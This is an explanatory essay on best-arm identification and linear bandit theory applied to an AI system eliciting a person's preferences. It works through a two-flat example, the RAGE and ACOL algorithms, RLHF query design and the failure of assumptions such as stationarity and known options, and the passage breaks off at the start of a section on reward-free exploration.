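# Best-arm identification as a model for asking people about their values: the assumptions that fail

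## What does best-arm identification assume about the person being asked?

Best-arm identification is the problem of finding the best of several options from as few noisy measurements as possible. Statisticians began studying it in the 1950s as ranking and identification problems. It now belongs to the theory of multi-armed bandits, the part of machine learning about choosing what to observe next. Its usual applications are drug trials, product tests and recommendation systems, but the same mathematics can describe an AI system that has to make a decision for a person and can ask that person questions first. The options are then the things the system could do, each measurement is an answer, and the noise is whatever makes the person answer the same question differently at different times. The theory gives such a system a rule for asking only what the decision needs and a bound on how often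 the decision will be wrong.

The bound rests on four assumptions: the system knows the options in advance and they do not change; the person's answers about any one option follow the same distribution from the first question to the last; the errors in those answers are independent; and every question is equally burdensome. These assumptions are natural for a thermometer but much less obviously true of a person. How much harm a false assumption does depends on where it enters the mathematics.

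### From bandits to the best arm

Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook *Bandit Algorithms* defines a bandit problem as a game played in rounds between a learner and an environment. In each round the learner picks an action and the environment returns a number, the reward. The actions are called "arms", and trying one is called "pulling" it, because a slot machine is also known as a one-armed bandit. Each arm has a probability distribution of rewards that the learner cannot see. Pulling an arm draws one sample from its distribution and none from the others.

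As Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, recount, Thompson introduced the model in 1933 for medical trials. There every pull is a patient, so the rewards matter as they come in. The usual aim in that setting, which goes back to Robbins in 1952, is to keep regret small. Regret is the difference between what the best arm would have paid over all the rounds and what the learner actually collected. If Δᵢ is the gap between the average reward of the best arm and that of arm i, and Tᵢ is the number of times the learner pulled arm i, then

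regret = Σᵢ Δᵢ · E[Tᵢ]

Best-arm identification drops this running account and evaluates only the arm that the learner names at the end. *Choosing Answers in ε-Best-Answer Identification for Linear Bandits* (Jourdan and Degenne, 2022) describes the wider family of such problems, pure exploration, as answering a question fast and reliably "while disregarding the accumulated cost". This suits asking people, because they can answer questions about a bad flat without having to live in it, so asking does no harm beyond the time it takes.

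Minimising regret conflicts with identifying the best arm. A learner that keeps regret low pulls the arm that looks best in almost every round, and its pulls of the weaker arms grow only logarithmically with the number of rounds. It therefore gathers evidence about the runner-up slowly, even though the final choice depends on that evidence. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 2011 result by Bubeck and coauthors that, for a given budget, any sampling strategy designed to minimise regret performs poorly when judged by the quality of the arm it finally recommends.

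### Confidence, budget and gaps

A best-arm identification procedure has a sampling rule for choosing the next query based on the answers so far, a stopping rule for deciding when to stop asking, and a recommendation rule for choosing which option to report as best. Theorists study these procedures in two settings.

In the fixed-confidence setting, whoever runs the procedure sets an error rate δ, say 0.05. The procedure must be delta-correct (most papers write δ-PAC, for "probably approximately correct"), meaning that it returns a wrong option with probability at most δ, whatever the true averages are. The better of two delta-correct procedures is the one with the lower sample complexity, which is the average number of queries it needs.

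The promise holds "whatever the true averages are", so it covers each person separately, including someone with very odd tastes, and doesn't rely on any knowledge of what people usually like. The one exception is a tie for the top place, which Kaufmann and colleagues exclude because two equally good options leave no single right answer to find. Near-ties are allowed but take many questions to resolve, which is why Jourdan and Degenne study the less strict goal of finding an option within a tolerance ε of the best.

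In the fixed-budget setting, the number of queries is given and the aim is to minimize the probability of a wrong choice. A twenty-item questionnaire is a fixed-budget problem, while an assistant that may keep asking until it has enough evidence faces a fixed-confidence one. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016) describes the fixed-confidence problem as deciding when to stop and the fixed-budget problem as deciding how to divide a resource. It also argues that the fixed-budget problem is significantly harder unless the learner already knows how hard its particular problem is. The theory of the fixed-budget problem is also less developed. According to *On Best-Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget in Non-Parametric Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), nobody had yet found an optimal strategy even for simple one-parameter families of distributions.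 However, Kaufmann and colleagues prove that with only two options, the two settings are equally hard when the noise is Gaussian, and the fixed-budget one is slightly easier when the answers are yes or no.

In both settings the difficulty comes from the gaps. Jamieson (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes, works through the simplest case, with two arms and noise of standard deviation 1. Pull each arm

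τ = 8 log(4/δ) / Δ²

times, rounded up, and choose the one with the higher average. (Logarithms here are natural.) With probability at least 1 − δ both averages then lie within Δ/2 of the truth, so they come out in the right order. For δ = 0.05 and a gap of 0.5, this takes 141 pulls of each arm. For a gap of 0.1 it takes 3,506. With more arms the total grows roughly as the sum of 1/Δᵢ² over all of them, and so an option that is far behind costs next to nothing to rule out while one close rival can cost more than all the rest together.

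### Ratings and comparisons

In the simplest version, the person answers each query by rating one thing with a number. Many people find it easier to say which of two things they prefer, and the bandit problem in which each query is a comparison is called dueling bandits. *Duel-Evolve* (2026), a method that improves a language model's output using the model's own pairwise preferences, uses this framework and describes two difficulties with it. Each comparison involves only two candidates, and each is noisy. The learner has to combine many comparisons into one ranking and decide as it goes which pair to compare next.

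The standard way to do this is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item i a hidden score sᵢ and sets the probability that a person prefers i to j at

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

If two items have equal scores, the person is equally likely to choose either. A lead of 0.5 gives the better item a 62% chance of winning a single comparison, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Errors are therefore most common when the person cares least which item wins. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) points out that the model depends only on differences between scores. Adding ten to every score changes no probability, so the zero point has to be set by convention, for instance by making all the scores sum to zero. Comparisons can therefore show that someone prefers one flat to another, but not whether either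 is worth renting. If the person might rent neither, that has to be one of the options.

A yes-or-no answer also carries less information than a number. Near a tie, the Bradley–Terry curve is almost a straight line with slope ¼, so a small lead of u shifts the average answer by about u/4, while a single answer has a standard deviation of about ½. The same lead would shift a rating with a standard deviation of 1 by u, so it takes about four comparisons to give as much information as one such rating. This assumes that the person can give such ratings on the same scale, which is a lot to assume.

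### The transductive linear bandit

In an ordinary bandit, pulling one arm gives no information about any other. This assumption fits preferences poorly, because someone who objects to noise in one flat will object to it in the next, and a learner ought to be able to use this.

Fiez, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits*, proposed a model with room for it. There are two sets, both finite and both known to the learner from the start. The query set X holds the questions that the learner may ask, and the decision set Z holds the options among which it must finally choose. Every query and every option is a list of d numbers, its features. A hidden vector θ, also of length d, holds the weight that the person gives to each feature. When the learner asks question xₜ at time t, the answer is

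rₜ = xₜᵀθ + ηₜ

Here xₜᵀθ is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight, and ηₜ is noise that is independent from one answer to the next, averages zero, and has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The learner must find, with probability at least 1 − δ, the option z⋆ in Z with the largest zᵀθ, while asking as few questions from X as possible. The problem is called "transductive" because the learner asks questions from one set, X, to choose an option from another, Z.

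Fiez and colleagues give the example of a bartender who pours a customer the affordable whiskies to find out which expensive one to recommend. Another example is a buyer looking for a home. Each home combines factors such as distance to work, school quality and crime rate, and each question is about one factor.

In a smaller version of the home-buyer's problem, an assistant has to pick one of two flats for someone who cares about quiet and nearness to work. Each flat is described by two numbers, the first for quiet and the second for nearness. Flat a has both features, so a = (1, 1). Flat b is near work but noisy, so b = (0, 1). The person's hidden weights are θ = (0.5, 0.4). Flat a is then worth 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and flat b is worth 0.4, so a is the right choice by 0.5. The assistant knows the features of both flats but not θ. It can ask how much quiet matters, which is the query (1, 0), or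 how much nearness matters, which is the query (0, 1). If the noise in each answer is normal with standard deviation 1, a single answer is of little use, because the average answer about quiet is 0.5 but nearly one in three will be below zero.

### The estimate and its interval

To combine the answers, the learner uses least squares. Write A for the matrix Σₜ xₜxₜᵀ, which records how often the learner has asked in each direction. The estimate is

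θ̂ = A⁻¹ Σₜ rₜxₜ

In the flat example, A is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the number of questions about quiet and the number about nearness. The formula then estimates the weight of each feature as the average of the answers about that feature.

How wrong can the estimate be? Put rₜ = xₜᵀθ + ηₜ into the formula, and what remains is θ̂ = θ + A⁻¹ Σₜ ηₜxₜ. The learner does not need to know the error in every direction, only in some particular direction y, such as the difference between two flats. In that direction the error is a weighted sum of the noise terms, Σₜ wₜηₜ, with weights wₜ = yᵀA⁻¹xₜ. The squares of these weights add up to yᵀA⁻¹y. From this Jamieson derives the interval on which everything else depends. For questions fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

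yᵀ(θ̂ − θ) ≤ √( 2 · yᵀA⁻¹y · log(1/δ) )

The same bound holds for errors in the opposite direction. (The general statement of this bound in Fiez and colleagues lacks the 2 under the root, evidently a misprint, since the 2 is there when they apply it.)

For the two flats, the difference is y = a − b = (1, 0), and yᵀA⁻¹y is one divided by the number of questions about quiet. With δ = 0.05, 25 such questions give a margin of 0.49, just under the true gap of 0.5, and 100 give a margin of 0.24. Questions about nearness do not affect the margin, because both flats are near work and that weight cancels.

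### Where the four assumptions enter

The *known options* enter through y. A learner that wants to name the best flat needs to know only how the flats compare, not what each is worth, so the directions that count are the differences z⋆ − z between the best option and each of its rivals. After 25 questions on each feature, the margin on the worth of flat a is 0.69, because it includes the errors in both weights, while the margin on its lead over b is 0.49. The list of options therefore determines which differences the questions have to measure and how sure the learner must be about each one. To make all the comparisons with the best option correct at once, Fiez and colleagues divide the permitted error δ by the number of options, which puts |Z| inside the logarithm. *Optimal Best-arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (Jedra and Proutiere, 2020) gives a stopping threshold that does not depend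 on the number of options, but its stopping test still checks the leading option against every other option, so it needs the list.

The model assumes *stationarity*, meaning that answers about the same thing keep the same distribution, by giving θ no time index. The estimate counts the first answer as much as the last, which is right only if all the answers are about the same θ. If the weight of quiet changed during the asking, the average of the answers would settle on the average of the person's weights at the times of asking, which may differ from the weight at the time of the decision. The model also assumes that θ exists before the first question.

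A procedure that discards earlier answers can still depend on this assumption. RAGE, the algorithm of Fiez and colleagues, works in rounds. In each round, it computes a new estimate from that round's answers alone and drops every option that trails another by a large enough margin. Dropped options never return, so later rounds still rely on the earlier θ even though they no longer use the earlier answers.

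The proof uses *independence* in one line. To bound the chance of a large error, Jamieson takes the expectation of exp(λ Σₜ wₜηₜ), where λ is a positive number chosen later, and splits it into a product with one factor for each answer. This split requires independence. The bound then depends on the sum of the squared weights, which is 1/n for n equal weights of 1/n, so the margin shrinks as one over the square root of n. If all n answers contained the same error, the weights would be added before squaring, and the result would be 1 however many questions the learner asked.

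Independence can also fail because a good procedure uses earlier answers to choose its next question. The questions then depend on past noise, so the weights wₜ do too, and the product no longer splits. RAGE avoids this by fixing all of a round's questions before the round begins and using only that round's answers in its estimate. Jedra and Proutiere pool all the answers and rely on more advanced probability theory that allows for this dependence. Both remedies handle dependence that the procedure itself creates, but neither helps if the person makes the same mistake every time. The model therefore also has to assume that the noise averages zero. A constant bias in the answers about quiet would go straight into the estimated weight for quiet, and asking more questions would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

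The *equal cost* assumption enters through the objective rather than the interval. The theory ranks delta-correct procedures by their expected number of queries, which is right only if every query is equally demanding for the person answering. If some questions take more effort than others, the quantity to minimise would be total effort, and a quick, vague question might be better than a sharp one that takes ten minutes of thought. Fiez and colleagues mention cost as a reason why X may be restricted, giving the example of a bartender who does not hand out samples of the most expensive whiskies. But their model only leaves out questions that are too expensive to ask, and counts every question in X as one query.

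### What the transductive model relaxes

Unlike the ordinary bandit, the transductive model doesn't require the learner to ask about the options themselves, which would be awkward with people. It reduces to the ordinary bandit if X and Z are the same set and each option has a feature that no other option shares. The assistant would then have to collect ratings of flats a and b. More generally, X may be a part of Z, as with the whiskies. It may be larger than Z, as when a laboratory also tests doses that no doctor could prescribe, because those doses reveal more about the drug. Or the two may have nothing in common, as with the home-buyer, who answers questions about single factors and never about a whole home. The flat example falls in between, because the question about nearness has the same features as flat b, (0, 1), while the question about quiet matches neither flat. The only condition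 is that the questions must together cover every direction that the decision depends on. An assistant that could ask only about nearness would never find out which flat to take, however many questions it asked.

This freedom depends on assuming that an option's worth is a weighted sum of its features. If a person cares about nearness to work only when the flat is quiet enough to sleep in, no θ in this model can represent their values unless someone adds "quiet and near" as a third feature.

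The other assumptions remain. The hidden vector does not change, the noise is independent, each question counts once, and both sets are known in advance. Jedra and Proutiere extend the theory from a finite list of options to a continuous set, the surface of a sphere, but the learner still knows the sphere from the start. Similarly, the assistant must know the features of every flat before it asks its first question, because it uses them to choose what to ask.

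## How many questions does it save to ask only what the decision needs?

When the four assumptions hold, the saving can be large. Fiez and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of questions any delta-correct procedure must ask, and give an algorithm that stays within logarithmic factors of it. They also show that a questionnaire written in advance can need many times more questions.

### The fewest questions that can be enough

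Suppose the learner gives each question x in X a share λₓ of its queries. Statisticians call the list of shares, λ, a design. Write A(λ) for Σₓ λₓxxᵀ. After n queries the matrix A of the last section is n times A(λ), so the variance of the estimate in a direction y is yᵀA(λ)⁻¹y / n. If the noise is normal with variance 1, the average number of queries before stopping, E[τ], satisfies

E[τ] ≥ log(1/(2.4δ)) · min_λ max_{z ≠ z⋆} [ (z⋆ − z)ᵀA(λ)⁻¹(z⋆ − z) / ((z⋆ − z)ᵀθ)² ]

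The fraction compares the best option z⋆ with one rival z. Its numerator is the variance that a single query would leave in the estimated lead of z⋆ over z, and its denominator is the square of the true gap. A rival can be hard to rule out because it is nearly as good as z⋆, or because the available questions reveal little about how the two differ. The maximum selects the hardest rival, since the procedure has to rule out all of them. The minimum selects the design that makes the hardest rival as easy as possible to rule out. The logarithm accounts for the required confidence and grows slowly as δ falls. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises it from 2.1 to 3.7, so cutting the error probability to a fifth takes about three quarters more questions.

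To prove the bound, Fiez and colleagues consider a second person, whose weights differ from θ just enough to make some rival the best option. A delta-correct procedure has to give these two people different recommendations, so it has to keep asking until their answers would look different. The second person who is hardest to tell from the first sets the bound. (The evidence in one answer is half the squared difference between the two people's average answers. The published proof leaves out the half, so its bound is true but could be twice as high.)

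### The gain for the two flats

For the two flats, z⋆ − z is a − b = (1, 0) and the gap is 0.5. If every query is about quiet, the numerator is 1 and the fraction is 1/0.25 = 4. Any delta-correct procedure must then average at least 2.12 × 4, or about 8.5, queries. Restoring the missing factor of 2 raises this bound to about 17.

A simple procedure with a guarantee needs somewhat more. From the confidence interval of the last section, Fiez and colleagues derive that 2 log(|Z|/δ) times the fraction is enough. With two flats and δ = 0.05 this is 2 × 3.69 × 4, or about 30 queries. Other designs change only the numerator:

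| Design | Numerator | Queries needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every query about quiet | 1 | 30 |
| Half about quiet, half about nearness | 2 | 59 |
| Half ratings of flat a, half ratings of flat b | 4 | 118 |

(The last section's figure of 25 questions is lower because it leaves δ undivided, which is enough with a single rival.)

Splitting the queries evenly between the features wastes half of them on a feature that both flats share. Asking for ratings of the flats themselves is even worse, because the assistant then has to subtract one noisy average from another, each based on only half the queries.

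The number of queries saved depends on how much the options have in common. If ten features described each flat and the two flats differed only in quiet, an even split would take about 295 queries, while the focused design would still take 30. But if the flats differed by the same amount in all ten features, the even split would be the best design and there would be nothing to save.

These counts also assume a gap of 0.5, which the assistant doesn't know, so it can't tell beforehand that 30 queries will be enough. It still knows which question to ask, because with two flats there is only one difference to measure.

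### RAGE, round by round

With more than two options, the best design depends on which option is best and how close its rivals are, and so on θ, which is what the learner is trying to find out. RAGE, short for Randomized Adaptive Gap Elimination, gets around this by starting with a rough comparison of all the options and refining it for those that are left. In round t it takes four steps:

1. *Design.* Take the differences between all pairs of surviving options, and find the shares λ that make the largest variance among them as small as possible. Call this variance ρ.
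2. *Query.* Ask 8 · (2^(t+1))² · ρ · (1 + ε) · log(|Z|²t²/δ) questions in those shares. The ε, normally 1/5, allows for rounding the shares to whole numbers of questions.
3. *Estimate.* Compute θ̂ by least squares from this round's answers.
4. *Eliminate.* Drop every option that trails another survivor by at least 2^−(t+2) according to θ̂.

RAGE stops when one option is left. The first round has enough questions that, with high probability, every estimated lead is within 1/8 of the truth. Any option more than 1/4 behind the best one then drops out, and the best one stays. Both figures halve with each new round. If ρ stayed the same, each round would need at least four times as many questions as the one before, but later rounds have fewer differences to cover, so ρ usually falls.

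The design step can find questions that a person would not think of. A standard test problem has d options that each have one feature of their own, plus one that is almost a copy of the first, with 0.99995 of the first feature and 0.01 of the second. The simulated user cares only about the first feature, with weight 2, so the first option is better than its near-copy by 0.0001. The other options are far behind and are eliminated early. The two remaining options differ almost entirely in the 0.01 of the second feature, so it is far more efficient to ask about the second option, which has that feature at full strength, even though this user does not want it at all. By the fraction in the lower bound, asking only about the two remaining options would take roughly 40,000 times as many questions.

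Over all rounds, RAGE asks at most the lower bound times a constant and some logarithmic factors, plus a small allowance for rounding, but the constant in the proof is large. For the two flats, the published formula gives 674 questions about quiet in the first round alone, compared with 17 under the lower bound. In Fiez and colleagues' simulations, with 20 runs per experiment, none of the algorithms chose a wrong option, although δ allowed an error rate of one in twenty, so they were evidently asking more questions than they needed to. RAGE is therefore more useful for choosing which questions to ask than for deciding how many.

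### What a fixed questionnaire can cost

Fiez and colleagues prove that a design fixed in advance, without knowledge of θ, can need a factor of d more queries than the best design for the person being asked. Their example has d/2 pairs of nearly identical options, and the person's favourite belongs to one of the pairs. Telling the two options in a pair apart takes many questions. A fixed questionnaire has to do this for every pair, because nobody knows in advance which pair will matter. An adaptive learner can first find the right pair, which is easy, and then use its remaining questions to tell those two options apart.

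If separating one pair takes about 1/γ questions, the fixed design needs on the order of d/γ questions and the best design for this person needs on the order of d + 1/γ. The ratio between them approaches d as the twins become more alike. Fiez and colleagues built this example to be as bad as possible for fixed designs. The two flats are at the other extreme, because the best questionnaire is known before the first answer. Adapting helps when many pairs of options are close and only one of those pairs turns out to be competing for first place.

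### Learning what a person will not accept

Sometimes a system already knows what to aim for but not what limits it must respect. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a manufacturer who wants the lowest-calorie cookie that at least 95% of customers will like. The manufacturer can easily count calories but needs tastings to find out what customers like.

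In constrained linear best-arm identification, the learner knows the reward of each option x but not the vector φ that determines its constraint value, φᵀx. An option is acceptable if its constraint value does not exceed a limit. Each query returns one option's constraint value plus noise, and the learner has to find the acceptable option with the highest reward.

Their lower bound resembles the one above, including the factor of 2. It replaces the gap with the distance between an option's constraint value and the limit, because an option near the limit is hard to classify. The maximum also covers only options whose reward is at least that of the right answer. For example, once we know that customers like one cookie, we don't need to find out whether they would like another with more calories.

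The algorithm, Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL), keeps a list of uncertain options, which are those that may or may not be acceptable given the answers so far and that are more rewarding than the best option known to be acceptable. In each round, ACOL computes the design that minimises the largest variance among the listed options' estimated constraint values, asks the questions in that design and updates its intervals. It then removes every option that is clearly acceptable, clearly unacceptable, or less rewarding than an acceptable one. When the list is empty, it returns the most rewarding acceptable option. Like RAGE, it discards earlier answers at the start of each round. A greedy variant, G-ACOL, keeps all the answers and always asks about the uncertain option with the widest interval, but the theory then requires intervals wider by a factor of about √d.

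In one synthetic test, only two options lay near the limit. Adding irrelevant features did not increase the number of queries ACOL needed, but it did increase the number needed by methods that spread their queries over all the options.

The main application is a simulated three-lane highway with one other car. The learner chooses among precomputed controllers, each a fixed sequence of 20 steering and acceleration commands. It knows the reward, which is for keeping a target speed, but not the constraint, which counts six kinds of bad driving, such as leaving the street or driving backwards. Getting too close to the other car has the greatest weight. Each query tries out one controller and returns a yes-or-no verdict. The researchers set the weights themselves, and a program, not human drivers or passengers, gave the verdicts. It drew each one at random with a probability that depended on the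 controller's constraint value.

ACOL found the right controller with fewer queries than any other method with a guarantee, including uniform querying, but it still needed about 100,000. When Lindner and colleagues replaced the theoretical width of the intervals with a hand-tuned one, about 1,000 queries were enough. Above a certain width, the tuned methods still always found the right controller, though no theorem guarantees this. At ten seconds per query, a person would need 278 hours to answer 100,000 queries and just under three hours to answer 1,000. So the guarantee, more than the choice of questions, makes the method impractical for people.

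### Constraints or penalties in a new situation

Lindner and colleagues also tested whether it is better to treat a person's objections as a limit or as a penalty. A penalty subtracts the constraint value, multiplied by some weight, from the reward. They compared the two in three scenarios with the same constraint vector. The car should keep its speed in the first scenario and pull over to the right in the second. In the third, it should keep its speed again, but three vehicles block the road.

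With the penalty weight from the first scenario, the car failed to pull over in the second because the penalty was too strong. In the third, it tried to squeeze between the vehicles to keep its speed. The car with the limit pulled over safely in the second scenario and stopped in front of the blockage in the third. Each scenario needed a different penalty weight, and even the smallest weight that made the driving acceptable gave a lower reward than the limit did. A penalty weight sets the trade-off between speed and safety, so the right weight depends on how much speed a violation would gain in that situation, while a limit has no such trade-off to adjust.

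This test used the true constraint vector, not one that ACOL had learned. It therefore supports expressing preferences as limits, but doesn't show that the result of a short, focused round of questions carries over to other decisions. It may not, because ACOL stops as soon as the current decision is clear, and by then may have learned little about features that matter only in other decisions. Similarly, an assistant that has asked only about quiet is unprepared to judge a new flat that differs in other ways.

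### Choosing queries for RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers learn a reward from human judgments and train a model to maximize it. Labelers compare or rank a model's answers to many prompts, and someone has to choose which prompts to send them. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) treats this choice as a design problem.

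In the version closest to RLHF, each query shows a labeler one prompt with K answers to rank. The rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two items. The labeler picks a favourite with probability proportional to e raised to its score, then picks from the rest in the same way until all are ranked. The algorithm, Dope, divides the queries among the prompts to minimise the largest total variance of the differences between answers to any one prompt. Mukherjee and colleagues extend a 1960 theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz to show that this is the same as maximising the determinant of the design matrix, which is easy to compute. The theorem also shows that, however many prompts are available, some best design uses at most d(d+1)/2 of them, where d is the number of features, so 36 features require at most 666 prompts.

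Dope is less selective than RAGE because it aims to rank the answers to every prompt rather than find a single best option. Every prompt is relevant to that goal, so the saving comes from skipping prompts that would repeat what others reveal. The design also doesn't use people's responses as they come in, so developers can send out all the queries at once.

In an experiment on 2,000 prompts with five answers each, from the Nectar dataset, Dope ranked the answers as well after 150 queries as its closest competitor did after 500. On 2,000 prompts with two answers each, from an Anthropic dataset, it needed 300 queries where its closest competitors needed 1,000. Mukherjee and colleagues drew the replies to these queries from a Plackett–Luce model fitted to each dataset's rankings, rather than asking labelers.

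*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses a similar design when the labeler compares two stretches of behaviour, such as two attempts by a robot at a task. The algorithm first collects pairs of attempts until the collection is informative enough. It then repeatedly selects the pair that adds the most information, stopping when the selection is as informative as the whole collection. Only the selected pairs go to the labeler, who can judge them in one sitting.

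Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright. With at most 150 comparisons, it did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning that queried the true reward 4.9 million times, and choosing the pairs by design reduced the number of comparisons further. They also cite a proof that this reduction is not guaranteed: in the worst case, an algorithm can keep regret at its usual low rate only if the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The labeler was again a program that judged each pair by the simulator's reward function, and they list this as a limitation.

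### Simulated labelers

A simulated labeler satisfies the four assumptions by construction. The experimenter fixes the options beforehand, the hidden weights don't change between questions, the program draws new noise for every answer, and every question takes the same effort. Experiments of this kind can show that one design is more efficient than another if the model is true, but they don't test whether the model is true of people.

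The distinction matters most for the designs that save the most questions, because they ask the same few repeatedly. If an assistant asks a program thirty times how much quiet matters, it gets thirty independent answers, but a person would probably remember their first answer and repeat it.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, used both kinds of labels. They compared five ways of representing uncertainty about a reward on 12 simulated control tasks, with a budget of 60 comparisons each. With synthetic labels, their method predicted new preferences at least as well as the others. Choosing questions actively did not always help. Of the three selection rules they tried, only the one that picks the question with the highest expected information about the reward let all five methods do at least as well as they did with random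 questions.

When Zhou and Biyik used labels from crowd workers, none of the five methods fitted the answers well. They attribute this to differences in the workers' preferences, which a method built to learn one person's reward cannot represent. This is plausible, but drifting answers or shared errors could also produce a poor fit, and we can't distinguish these causes from pooled labels alone.

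## What if the options are unknown when the questions are chosen?

An assistant choosing between flats a and b should ask only about quiet, because the flats differ in nothing else. Suppose it has done this, and a third flat comes on the market before the person signs anything. Flat c is as noisy as b but much nearer to work, so c = (0, 3). With the person's weights of 0.5 for quiet and 0.4 for nearness, c is worth 1.2 and a only 0.9, so c is now the best flat. The assistant can't tell, because it never asked how much nearness matters.

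The theory assumes that the decision set Z is fixed and known before the first question. That assumption can fail in several ways. Theory deals well with sets that are very large or continuous but still known, and fairly well with options that come later from a distribution the system knows. It has much less to offer when options arrive without warning, as flat c did, or when an optimiser produces them by searching for whatever the learned preferences score highly, as happens when developers train a language model against a reward model.

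### Large and continuous sets

A long list of options adds few questions by itself, because the number of questions depends on the number of options only through a logarithm. With δ = 0.05, going from two flats to two million raises log(|Z|/δ) from 3.7 to 17.5, so it takes less than five times as many questions if the hardest comparison stays the same. But a longer list usually makes that comparison harder, because it is likely to contain closer rivals. A continuous set normally contains options arbitrarily close to the best, so the learner has to settle for one within some tolerance ε.

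*In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (Russo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the finite case as well understood and the continuous case as much less understood. Its method, C-ICPE, trains neural networks on simulated problems to choose queries, decide when to stop and make a recommendation. Like the transductive bandit, it has separate sets of queries and options, but both can be continuous. Russo and colleagues tried it on tasks such as finding the best point on a sphere and locating the highest copper concentration from a few soil samples.

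The guarantee behind C-ICPE is weaker than delta-correctness. Under it, the recommendation is good enough with probability at least 1 − δ when the problem is drawn from a known prior distribution. If each problem is a person, a procedure with δ = 0.05 could meet this standard by always being right about 95% of people and always wrong about the 5% with unusual tastes. The theorem also applies to an ideal procedure, which the trained networks only approximate. The system still has to know the whole set of possible recommendations before it starts.

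### What it costs to prepare for flat c

To compare a with c, the assistant has to estimate the person's weights in the direction a − c = (1, −2). If it gives a share λ₁ of its queries to quiet and λ₂ to nearness, the variance factor yᵀA(λ)⁻¹y is 1/λ₁ for a against b and 1/λ₁ + 4/λ₂ for a against c. The 4 appears because a and c differ by two units of nearness, which doubles the effect of any error in that weight and so quadruples its variance.

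| Shares for quiet and nearness | Factor, a against b | Factor, a against c | Queries to settle a against b | Chance that c then comes out ahead of a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | infinite | 30 | no estimate |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.25 | 21.25 | 37 | 65% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 59 | 77% |
| 1/3 and 2/3 | 3 | 9 | 89 | 83% |

The best design for the current decision is useless for the new one. Giving a fifth of the queries to nearness adds only seven questions and makes the new comparison possible, though not reliable. After that, the returns diminish. An even split takes another 22 questions and raises the chance of ranking c correctly by 12 percentage points. The last design, which is the best possible one for comparing a with c, takes 30 more questions and adds 6 points.

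None of these designs comes close to answering the new question with 95% confidence. The formula that gave 30 queries for a against b gives 738 for this question, even under the last design, because the gap is smaller (0.3 instead of 0.5) and the factor is larger.

Flat c is also three times as near to work as any flat the assistant was originally considering, so its estimated worth depends on the assumption that the third unit of nearness is worth as much as the first. Someone who is glad to cut an hour's commute to twenty minutes may care little about cutting it further to five. The assistant would not discover this by asking the question (0, 1) more times.

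### Averaging over the options that may come

If the assistant knows how often flats like c turn up, it can choose the design with the lowest average variance factor over the comparisons it expects. Suppose one decision in ten will be between a and c and the rest between a and b. The average factor is then 1/λ₁ + 0.4/λ₂, which is lowest when about 61% of the questions are about quiet. The factors become 1.63 for the common decision and 12 for the rare one. So the assistant asks 63% more questions than the common decision needs, to be reasonably prepared for the rare one.

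Optimizing for the average gives little protection against rare options. If flat c appeared in only one of every thousand decisions, the best design on average would use 6% of its queries on nearness and leave a factor of 68 for the comparison with c. That is reasonable if all mistakes are about equally bad, but not if the rare decision has the most at stake.

Policy identification in contextual bandits applies the same idea to rules instead of single choices. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information, the context, before each choice. The context could be the list of flats available in a given week. The learner looks for the best policy, meaning the rule for picking a flat from any such list whose picks are worth the most on average over future weeks. The individual flats can be new, provided that the weeks come from the distribution the learner prepared for. A policy that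 is nearly optimal on average may still choose badly in an unusual week.

### Preparing for everything at once

When there is no distribution to average over, the usual fallback is a G-optimal design, which depends only on the questions, not the options. It minimizes the largest variance factor among the questions, the maximum of xᵀA(λ)⁻¹x over X. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that this minimum is d, the number of features, however many questions there are. After n queries, the variance of the estimated answer to any question in X is then at most d/n.

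Degenne, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Gamification of Pure Exploration for Linear Bandits*, bound the number of queries needed when the questions and the options are the same set. For very small δ, the best possible procedure needs about T⋆ log(1/δ) queries, and T⋆ is at most 8d/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the best option and the runner-up. A G-optimal design guarantees only this upper bound. It can need more queries than the best procedure, partly because it measures the value of each option instead of the differences between them, which wastes queries on features that the options share.

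For this reason Fiez and colleagues call G-optimal designs "woefully loose" for finding the best option, but their criticism assumes that the options are known. A learner that doesn't know which features its future options will share can't save questions by skipping those features. When each question is about a single feature, the G-optimal design divides the questions evenly among the features. In the ten-feature example of the last section, this took 295 queries, while a focused design took 30. The other 265 queries prepare the learner for flats that differ in some other way.

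Even then, the guarantee doesn't cover every possible flat equally, because the bound of d applies only to the questions in X. If an option is a weighted sum of those questions, its variance factor can be as high as d times the square of the sum of the absolute weights. Flat c is three times the question about nearness, so its factor under the even split is 2 × 9 = 18. For a flat at (0, 10), the factor would be 200. The guarantee is weaker for unforeseen options that are more extreme than what the learner asked about.

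### Exploring before anyone sets a goal

Reinforcement learning theorists have studied a similar problem with the roles reversed, where the system explores its surroundings first and learns its goal only later. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) study an agent that moves between S states by choosing among A actions, for H steps at a time. The agent first explores without any reward. It then receives one or more reward functions and has to find a nearly optimal policy for each without collecting more data.

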